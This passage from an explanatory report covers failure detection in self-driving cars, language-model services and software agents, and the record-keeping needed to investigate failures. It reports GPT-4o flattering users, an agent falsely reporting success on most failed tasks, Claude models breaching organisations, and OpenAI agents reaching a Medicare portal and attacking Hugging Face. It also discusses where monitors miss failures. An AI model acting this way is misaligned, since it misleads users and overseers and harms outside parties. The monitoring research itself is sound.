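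No part of the system registered any of this as a fault. A check for consistency over time could have used the changing classes as a warning sign. Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms were making the car brake or swerve unnecessarily. In this case, the delay took up most of the time left to respond to a real hazard.

A camera inside the car showed the safety driver looking down for much of the trip, and records from a streaming service showed that a television programme was playing on her phone. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety management and supervision as contributing factors.

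### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, struck her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

The taxi's fallback caused this second part of the harm. After a collision, the software had to choose between staying put and moving out of traffic. Cruise explained in its recall report that the collision detector had registered the collision but misclassified it as a side impact, so the car pulled over.

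Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, later examined the recordings. A side camera had captured the pedestrian's feet and lower legs from the impact until the taxi's final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The footage therefore showed what had happened, although the car's software had recorded a side collision followed by a normal manoeuvre.

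The recordings also mattered because Cruise's first reports left out the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had at first shown it only the video up to the initial stop, and that the department had learned of the rest from another agency. Cruise disputed this. Lawyers hired by the company concluded that its staff had tried to play the whole video but had not pointed out the dragging. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees vehicle defects and recalls, a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports.

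### Tesla's detector for poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone. It also introduced a "degradation detection system", which is supposed to detect when glare, fog, dust or the like impairs the cameras' view and warn the driver.

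NHTSA opened an inquiry in October 2024, after four crashes that Tesla had reported under a federal order. The opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024), described the problem as a failure to react properly to poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the stage before it decides whether to seek a recall. The new opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. It instead describes the alleged defect as the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

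In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed more crashes of this kind. In each of those, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

These two failures can easily occur together. If the monitor judges visibility from the same camera images as the driving software, glare that hides the car in front may also keep the monitor from detecting that the view is obstructed. A radar or laser scanner could reveal the problem by detecting the car that the camera missed. NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain how its monitor detects an obstructed view and which conditions it cannot detect.

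A warning just before a crash is hardly better than none, because a car at 65 mph travels 145 metres in the five seconds assumed earlier for a driver's reaction. A monitor that usually works may also make drivers less careful, because they can take the absence of a warning as a sign that the cameras see well. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter with 24 questions for Tesla, says that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the car had met conditions it could not handle, or that they needed to intervene.

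### What nine crashes can show about the monitor

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. When the engineering analysis opened, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla concluded that the updated monitor might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. NHTSA says its concerns cover both the original and the updated version.

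The count of nine is probably too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. The agency is also examining six more recent crashes that may be related. In a separate audit, NHTSA (2025) asked why Tesla had submitted some crash reports late. Tesla blamed a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

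Even a complete list of crashes cannot provide the monitor's miss rate, because it includes only cases where the system failed. Nobody outside Tesla knows how often the monitor warned the driver in time when there was fog or glare. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the missing counts of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct silences for both versions of the monitor, which Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It also asks for the alarm thresholds and the number of training examples that show fog, glare or dust.

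NHTSA also asks about changes that could have made warnings rarer or easier to overlook. It asks what Tesla did from April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether this increased the number of misses. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen can miss a silent yellow message, so an alert that Tesla counts as a detection may have gone unnoticed.

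In an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a method called direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the tests behind this claim and for an assessment of whether the method would have helped in each crash. It has also asked for the background to an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Tesla must also comment on several public statements, including one by its chief executive, Elon Musk, that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". Musk was replying to a post saying that the system struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

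Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. At the company's request, NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline for eight of the 24 questions to 23 September. These eight include the question about unnecessary braking and its effect on misses, but not the questions about the yellow alert and the error counts for the two versions of the monitor. In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the engineering analysis as an active probe, so whether the monitor has a defect in the legal sense remains undecided.

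### Waymo and the stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and to wait until the bus has finished loading or unloading. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened. The cars had long had features that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes wrongly treated a car waiting behind or beside a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way. These features had not caused this problem before the prediction method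 changed. Similarly, in the simulation by Terrosi and colleagues, retraining one part of a car reduced the benefit of another, unchanged part.

The failure triggered no alarm on the road. Waymo reports that the sensors that detect pedestrians and prevent collisions kept working throughout, and that the car followed its plan exactly. A monitor checking for faulty sensors or unfamiliar images would have had nothing to detect.

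Waymo's monitoring of its fleet data picked out an event on 22 September in which a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Waymo later judged this to be the first known case of the behaviour. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. The company decided on 30 October to release a correction outside its normal schedule, and installed it in all affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

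People outside the company were noticing at the same time. A television station in Atlanta broadcast a video of a Waymo car driving around a school bus (NPR, *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*, 2025). On 17 October, NHTSA opened an inquiry because of a media report on an incident in Atlanta on 22 September (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). The car had stopped and then driven around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before.

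The most complete record came from Austin, where cameras on the school buses film vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. When the school district's lawyers sent Waymo a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), on 20 November, the cameras had recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

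The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets while children travel to and from school, and Waymo refused. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its recent updates were sufficient. Waymo filed a recall for 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. Every car already had the correction, so the recall required no further work.

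### Whether Waymo's fix worked

Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo had assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that updates were in place. They are only weak evidence that the fix didn't work, because it was not fully installed until 17 November and some of these cars may still have had the old software.

Bus cameras recorded another violation on 19 December, after a software update, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had counted 23 violations in all by late January.

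That is four more than on 20 November. There were about six weeks of school in between, excluding holidays, so the earlier rate of 1.5 violations a week would have led to about nine. At that rate, the probability of four or fewer would have been about 5%. So Waymo was probably right that its cars had improved, but they still passed buses, as the district said.

The best-documented case after the fix unfolded differently from those in the recall report. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, reconstructs it from video. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a bus in Austin was picking up students with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active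 signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

In this case the car had stopped and asked for help, as a cautious design should. The human assistant who served as the fallback made the error. If Waymo had tested its correction by replaying the September events, the car might have passed every test, because in those events its software had wrongly determined that the car was in the way. The NTSB has not yet explained the assistant's answer or determined a probable cause.

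There are other signs of more than one cause. Lung and Carlson (2026) report in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* that Waymo and the school district met in December to review data on the buses' light patterns, which suggests that the cars also had trouble recognising the signals. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025, according to Blad. If any of these happened before the August release, the recall report's explanation does not apply to them.

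### Waymo's safety record

Waymo responds that its cars safely pass thousands of school buses a week and handle them better than human drivers do. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said that none of the improper passes had led to a collision and that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. Waymo claims that, across all its driving, its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that analyses by the website Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

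The overall record may well be as good as Waymo says, but it mostly reflects ordinary driving, so a car with an excellent record can still have a fault that appears only beside a stopped school bus.

The comparison with 10,000 human violations is also incomplete, because human drivers in Austin meet far more school buses than Waymo's cars do. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter for both. Still, human drivers clearly break this law often. On 12 January, five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, although one of the five was following the Waymo car.

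The 23 passes without a collision are limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, the risk of a collision could still be as high as about 13% per pass.

### NHTSA's second look

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles, to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), by Bot Mutiny, notes that the agency has not published the total.

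Readers can learn little about how well the fix worked from the word "most" without the total and the dates. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, and there were about 36 weeks of school between then and the query. If Waymo's cars passed one bus a week before the fix and one every three weeks afterwards, there would be 9 incidents before and 12 after. Most would have happened after the fix, even though it cut the rate by two thirds. If the fleet also drove more miles in the second period, the rate per mile would have fallen even further.

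The same figures would still mean that cars kept passing stopped buses for a year after Waymo reported that it had solved the problem. The query cites the continuing incidents as a reason to investigate, but it has not established that the remedy failed.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but a citation requires a camera or a witness, and then a police officer who follows up. The 22 September event that Waymo's monitoring found led to no citation. In a city whose buses have no cameras, a year without citations would be very weak evidence of improvement.

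To check such a fix, an investigator needs the violation rate per encounter before and after it, from a source independent of the car's perception. If a car fails to recognise the flashing lights, its log may show that it correctly passed a parked bus. Bus cameras avoid this problem, but they cover only the buses that carry them. If 3,000 filmed encounters with stopped buses produced no violation, the rule of three would put the rate below 1 in 1,000. Waymo's cars may meet that many buses in about a week, given the company's figure of thousands of encounters a week nationwide, but collecting the film would require the cooperation of many school districts. The districts would also have to keep filming after later software releases, because a routine update introduced the September 2025 fault.

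## How failures of language models and software agents were found

When a Waymo car passes a stopped school bus, it breaks a written rule, and a camera on the bus can record it. A company that sells answers from a language model rarely has such a clear test. If a user asks for a letter to a landlord, thousands of letters would do, so a program can't check the answer by comparing it with a single correct one. Requests also change from day to day, so a week of weaker answers may only mean that people asked harder questions.

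Users usually can't send the same request to last month's version of a model, and they may not know which model answered them. *ChatGPT Is Breaking Across Multiple Systems*, a complaint on OpenAI's user forum, describes hasty answers that ignored details. Other users suspected that a weaker model was answering, but the poster had no way to check. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users accused OpenAI as early as 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber", and OpenAI denied having changed its models significantly after release. In at least three later cases, though, the complaints were right and the company explained in detail what had gone wrong.

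### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that overlapped in August and September 2025 and made answers from its Claude models worse.

| Fault | Began | Corrected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for very long texts | 5 August | 4 September | Worse answers from the model Sonnet 4 |
| Wrong setting on servers with one type of chip | 25 August | 2 September | Stray Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code |
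| Error in the selection of the next word | 25 or 26 August | 4 to 12 September | The most probable word was sometimes missing from the choice |

At first, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how traffic was distributed made it much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users got one poor answer after another while others noticed nothing.

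The word-selection fault was the hardest to diagnose. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software then draws one at random from the most probable. Anthropic used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens quickly, but on some server configurations it returned completely wrong results. If "Paris" has a probability of 95% and the method misses it, the software picks from the tokens that share the remaining 5%, and the sentence may still read smoothly. A workaround had hidden this fault since December 2024. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they believed they had fixed the underlying problem.

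The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and the fault varied with unrelated conditions, such as whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic never reproduced the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the change there anyway.

### Why Anthropic's tests missed the faults

Anthropic normally tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group first. It says its evaluations were too noisy and did not capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

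A rare fault has little effect on an average score. Suppose a model answers 80% of test questions correctly, and a fault halves that accuracy on the requests it affects. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the average score falls by 0.32 percentage points. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of the score is about 1.3 points, so the drop is too small to detect reliably. Reducing the 95% margin of error to 0.32 points would take more than 60,000 questions. If the fault affected 16% of requests, the score would fall by 6.4 points, and 1,000 questions would be enough to detect it.

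Even a large benchmark can detect a routing fault only if its questions take the same path through the servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. It also added a check for unexpected characters before each release.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. Complaints jumped on 29 August, but the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with that day's traffic change. Privacy rules also restricted the engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, so they often could not examine the failures directly.

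After Anthropic found the word-selection fault in Haiku 3.5, user complaints that matched the same pattern led it to extend the diagnosis to another model, Opus 3. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the incident on its status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, more than two weeks after the fault began.

### The model that agreed too much

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

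OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed its review. The model did well on most of OpenAI's fixed test sets, including those for behaviour, and the small share of users who received it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time, yet none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed the testers' unease against the good scores and decided to release the update, a decision it later called wrong.

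OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the signals that reward the model during training, and such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The A/B test had much the same weakness because it also relied on ratings, along with users' preferences and usage patterns. A larger test would have measured users' approval more precisely but would not have revealed that relying on approval was the problem.

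OpenAI also suspects that several changes, each beneficial when tested separately, together caused the problem. This is a reason to test the model with all the changes combined for the specific behaviour.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the release was complete, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Detection was much faster than at Anthropic, probably because the update reached everyone and changed something people notice in ordinary conversation.

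OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behaviour problems could now block a release even when the measured results look good, and that it planned to let volunteers try some updates earlier.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

A year later, Anthropic investigated another month of complaints, this time about Claude Code. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April 2026, attributes them to three changes in the software around the model. Anthropic quickly ruled out a fault in the servers that run the model.

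In one deliberate change, Anthropic reduced the agent's default amount of reasoning on 4 March because long waits made the program appear frozen. Anthropic's tests showed only a slight loss of quality, but users found the agent noticeably less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April.

The second was a silent failure. From 26 March, the program was supposed to delete the agent's older reasoning once when a user returned after more than an hour, but a bug made it delete the reasoning again at every later turn. The agent kept working with less and less information about why it had taken its earlier steps, and users noticed that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools.

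Human and automated code reviews missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so tests lasting a few minutes could not trigger it. Two unrelated experiments also made it hard to reproduce, one of them by suppressing the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and fixed the bug on 10 April. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. When given enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

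The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction for the agent to write at most 25 words between actions and usually at most 100 in its final answer. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions to measure the effect of each, and used a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop. They withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

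Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples made the diagnosis possible. InfoQ (2026) reports that one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from studying code before changing it to editing straight away. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but the symptoms it describes closely match those she found. The session files let her compare the agent's behaviour over time, which a user who remembers only a few bad answers can't do.

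Complaints can also point to problems that the company's measurements don't show. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, OpenAI's inquiry into its own programming agent, found reports that the agent sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed, which is risky if something interrupts the process. Users also said that tasks took much longer than before, although OpenAI's monitoring had shown no clear slowdown. In May 2026, the head of Codex acknowledged two further bugs that had reduced quality for 48 hours, according to Editor J's blog post *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7*. The acknowledgement was a short public message, without the detail of Anthropic's account.

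### Agents that report success after failing

A software agent can report whether it completed its task, but these reports can be wrong. In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the language model qwen3.7-plus on 361 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark in which an agent operates a desktop computer through screenshots, clicks and typing. The agent fully solved 290 tasks and failed 71. It finished 64 of the failed tasks by reporting success and never used the command for declaring a failure, so an operator who relied on its reports would not have learned of any of the failures.

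The agent's working notes were more informative. In one failed run it wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Phrases like this appeared in 83% of failed runs and 45% of successful ones, but failed runs were also 2.4 times as long, so the phrases had more chances to appear.

CURA is a monitor that reads these notes, the screenshots and other records of the run, without access to the model's internal values. At every step it combines six signals into a score S. They include recent phrases about changing approach, the amount of text produced, and how far the screen differs from what a predictor trained on successful runs expects. It then updates a running total:

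W_new = max(0, W_old + S − 0.5)

The alarm goes off when W reaches a threshold, which was about 17 for a false-alarm limit of 10%. If S stays at 2.5, W rises by 2 at each step and triggers an alarm at the ninth step. If S falls below 0.5, W shrinks, so a run doesn't trigger an alarm merely by being long, as it could with STAC. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold with Learn-then-Test, using only successful runs and limiting only false alarms.

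At the 10% limit, CURA detected 30 of the 71 failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and raised false alarms in 19 of the 290 successful runs. The next table compares the share of failures CURA detected with the shares detected by two simpler alarms, one based on the amount of text the agent produced and one on the number of steps. The figures for CURA come from runs not used to set it up.

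| False-alarm limit | CURA | Amount of text | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 24% | 27% | 18% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 34% |
| 20% | 56% | 38% | 47% |

At the 10% limit, CURA's lead amounts to about five failures, so the evidence that it beats a simple step limit is modest.

CURA detected 61% of failures in tasks that involved several programs, but only 22% in browser tasks and none in document or media-player tasks. The missed runs usually ended quickly, with little repetition and a confident false report of success. In one document task, the agent carried out its plan correctly, but the plan rested on wrong assumptions about the required formatting, which the agent's behaviour didn't reveal. The model's token probabilities helped to predict failures only insofar as they reflected the length of the run, and a language model that judged single screenshots did no better than chance.

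The threshold also depended on the agent. When Kumar and colleagues switched to a stronger planning model, Claude Opus 5, on the same benchmark, CURA's false-alarm rate tripled. An operator who upgrades any part of an agent therefore needs to reset the threshold using new successful runs.

In another test, Claude Opus 5 was used to correct the agent during the run whenever CURA raised an alarm. The alarm went off in 38 of 70 failed tasks, and 23 of these then succeeded, the same number as when Opus 5 planned all 70 from the start. Some of the 23 might have succeeded on a second attempt even without Opus 5. The researchers also reran the 46 successful tasks that had triggered a false alarm, and 8 of them now failed, which left a net gain of 15 tasks. Stopping the agent at every alarm would have reduced its success rate from 80% to 72%.

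### Repetition as a warning sign

A simpler monitor uses only the order of an agent's actions, not what the agent writes. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) turned recorded runs into a map whose points are types of action, such as searching, editing and submitting. They then traced each new run's path through the map and calculated a cycle rate, which measures how much the path loops. The table shows results for SWE-agent, which repairs reported bugs in software. The second column gives the share of alarms that were correct.

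| Alarm when the cycle rate exceeds | Correct alarms | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.750 | 86.4% | 85.2% |
| 0.842 | 90.5% | 65.3% |
| 0.917 | 95.6% | 38.9% |
| 0.957 | 100% | 11.3% |

Despite its high scores, the alarm in the first row distinguishes failed runs from successful ones only slightly. The agent failed in 84.3% of these runs, so a monitor that raised an alarm in every run would be right 84.3% of the time and catch every failure. The published figures imply that the alarm in the first row would also go off in about 72% of successful runs.

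The strictest threshold is more useful, and Cho and colleagues recommend it for automatic responses such as resetting the agent, where a false alarm is disruptive. But the test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so by the rule of three the actual false-alarm rate could still be almost 5%. This threshold also misses nearly nine in ten failures.

Many of those are probably quick failures like the ones CURA misses. Cho and colleagues found that SWE-agent got stuck in 44% of its failures, taking 99 steps on average. In the other 56%, it took an average of 29 steps and nearly always submitted a finished but wrong repair. On WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs contained more loops than failed ones, so an alarm for repetition would mostly interrupt runs that were going to succeed.

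### How long agent incidents went unnoticed in 2026

An agent can also complete its task while causing harm elsewhere, which no measure of task success will detect. The table shows when four problems from 2026 occurred, when the company responsible identified them, and when the public learned of them.

| Incident | Happened | Company identified it | Became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code deletes its earlier reasoning | From 26 March | By 10 April | 23 April |
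| Claude models breach three organisations during security tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July |
| An OpenAI agent gains access to an Australian Medicare portal | June | August | September |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July |

Of the two longer-running problems at Anthropic, the Claude Code bug went from complaint to diagnosis faster, because thousands of people were using the program and could see that something was wrong. The security tests had no such users. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that the breaches dated back to April, so at least three months passed before Anthropic disclosed the earliest. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took between one and three months to discover the access.

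Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. The evaluation group METR later reconstructed the events from the agents' records and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Much of this evidence probably existed before OpenAI identified its agents as the source.

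Four cases are too few to establish a typical delay. Monitors such as CURA might not have shortened these delays, because they look for signs that an agent is struggling with its task. An agent that enters the wrong system without difficulty may show no such signs. To notice this kind of failure, the operator has to compare the systems the agent contacted with those it was allowed to use.

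## What to record before anything goes wrong

METR could reconstruct the attack on Hugging Face because the agents' messages still existed. Evidence close to a failure is often lost sooner, and some of it is never saved from the machine's memory unless someone has turned on recording beforehand. Even a large company can have gaps in its records. Tesla's crash data, for example, are incomplete.

### The order in which evidence disappears

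Investigators of computer crime usually collect the shortest-lived evidence first, for example by copying a computer's memory before its hard disk. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a similar order for AI systems.

| | Evidence | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Activations and other values in the AI processor's memory | New calculations overwrite them, sometimes within one request |
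| 2 | The assembled input | It usually disappears with the request unless the server logs it |
| 3 | Messages to and from other systems, in transit | Only a recorder that is already running can catch them |
| 4 | The program's state in the computer's main memory | Investigators can copy it in principle, but it is hard to interpret |
| 5 | Logs of requests and answers | They usually survive if logging was on |
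| 6 | Documents that the system looks up | They change whenever someone updates the collection |
| 7 | An agent's saved actions and memory | They survive if the agent's software stores them |
| 8 | The network's weights | They are stable, but outsiders cannot get them |
| 9 | Training data and records of the training | They are the most stable, and usually stay with the developer |

The assembled input is everything the model receives, including the system prompt, earlier messages and any documents the software has looked up. It is usually much more than the user typed. When Claude Code deleted its own earlier reasoning, the deletion would have been visible in a log of the assembled input, but not in a log of only the user's messages and the agent's replies.

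The first three rows are the most important to record before a failure, because nobody can collect this evidence afterwards. For a robot, recording the scene is also a high priority, because someone will soon clean up evidence such as a broken cup.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun say that nobody has yet tested their procedure on a set of real investigations. The order also depends on the system. Logs that a company keeps for six months outlast a document collection that it updates every day, so an operator should find out how long each item lasts in its own system.

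### Who can reach the evidence

The evidence that best explains a failure is often the hardest for the first affected party to get. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an imaginary financial advice firm whose assistant runs on another company's language model. The assistant begins to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually triggers an unauthorised transaction.

The firm has the logs, the document collection and the records of the assistant's actions. It can show that the suspicious document alone does not reproduce the behaviour, but it cannot look inside the model. The supplier has the weights and the training data, and links the behaviour to poisoned training examples. A regulator starts with only the harmful answers, and by the time it investigates, the supplier has updated the model. The regulator can show that the assistant gave harmful advice, but not whether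 the cause lay in the model or in its inputs.

This pattern has exceptions, such as the Claude Code fault, whose symptoms a user could document from session files. But a firm that depends on someone else's model should have a contract that specifies which versions the supplier keeps, for how long, and who may examine them.

### A recording plan

An investigator needs enough information to repeat the network's calculation and to see what people did at the time. The table shows what to record for a learned controller and for a language-model service.

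| | Learned controller | Language-model service |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Images and sensor readings exactly as the network received them | The full assembled input |
| Outputs | Planned and actual movements | The answer, and every tool call with its result |
| Scores | The monitor's score and threshold at each step | The same, plus the probabilities of the chosen tokens |
| Versions | Weights, image-processing software, monitor | Model, server software, type of server and chip |
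| Seeds and settings | Random seed for each plan, speed limits | Random seed, temperature, amount of reasoning |
| Clock | One common clock for cameras, controller and motors | Time of each request and tool call |
| Human actions | Stops, takeovers, dismissed alarms | Changed instructions, approvals, complaints |

A random seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. If the seed isn't recorded, a controller that draws its plans at random may produce a different plan when engineers rerun it on the same image. An answer can also depend on the other software and on the route a request takes through the servers, so recording the seed alone is not enough. Anthropic's faults in 2025 affected only some types of server and chip. If engineers log which server produced each answer, they can compare complaint rates across server types.

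Clocks matter because if the camera's clock runs a tenth of a second behind the controller's, each command will appear next to the wrong image. Human actions should also be recorded, because they can cause failures. If Waymo had not recorded its remote assistant's answer "No", the car that then passed the school bus would seem to have misread the bus's signals by itself.

Engineers should also be able to trace a deployed model back to its training data. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide to the EU's logging rules, suggests unique identifiers for data sets and training processes.

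### Storage for one robot

Suppose a robot arm has two cameras with 640 × 480 pixels and three bytes of colour per pixel, and its network reads both of them ten times a second. The images take up

640 × 480 × 3 × 2 × 10 ≈ 18.4 million bytes per second

This is 66 gigabytes (GB) an hour, or 531 GB in an eight-hour shift. Six months of recordings, from about 125 shifts, take up 66 terabytes (TB). If storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, the operator pays about $1,300 a month for one robot.

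The other records are small. Positions, commands and scores, at a hundred numbers per step, take up about 0.1 GB a shift. A controller with three billion weights of two bytes each takes up 6 GB, so the operator can keep every version it has used. It doesn't need to store activations, because it can recompute them from the same inputs, weights and software.

Compressed video at two megabits a second per camera takes up only 14 GB a shift, or 1.8 TB in six months. A person watching it can see that the cup slipped. But compression changes the pixels, so the network may respond differently to the video than it did to the original images.

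### What an alarm-triggered buffer loses

The robot could instead keep only the last minute of images in memory, replacing the oldest as new ones arrive. When the monitor raises an alarm, the robot saves that minute and the next one, which together take up 2.2 GB. Crash recorders in ordinary cars use a similar buffer. The EU's technical rules for them, on EUR-Lex, define "capture" as buffering data in temporary storage, where it is continually updated.

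The robot in the earlier example fails in 20 of 1,000 runs, and its monitor raises 16 correct alarms and 98 false ones. If each run lasts a minute, full recording takes up about 1,100 GB, while the buffer saves at most 252 GB, most of it from successful runs.

The other four failures raise no alarm, so the robot overwrites the images unless another alarm happens to go off within a minute. When a customer reports a chipped cup a week later, there are no images left to examine. Developers who use only saved recordings to improve the monitor also have a misleading sample, because it rarely includes the failures the monitor misses.

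A random sample of runs shows what normal operation looks like, but a 5% sample has only a 5% chance of including any particular missed failure. To reliably keep the data on such failures, the robot has to store everything until they are likely to have been detected. In *Evaluation Blindness*, incidents with faulty evaluation took a median of 30 days to detect. Storing exact images for 30 days, or about 21 shifts, takes 11 TB and costs about $220 a month. Even then, the images would have expired before detection in up to half of the incidents with faulty evaluation.

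### Proving which system gave an answer

Even good logs may not show which system produced an answer, because a provider can change the model or its settings without changing the version name. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped link between an output and the exact model version, settings, retrieved documents and serving conditions that produced it. They say investigators still lack this capability.

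A simple version could use hashes and digital signatures, which are standard tools in computer security. A hash function turns a file into a short code, and changing even one weight gives a different code. Attestation might then work as follows:

1. When a server loads the model, it computes hashes of the weights, the software and the settings.
2. For each answer, it adds the time and hashes of the assembled input and the answer.
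3. It signs the whole list with a secret key and gives the customer a copy as a receipt.
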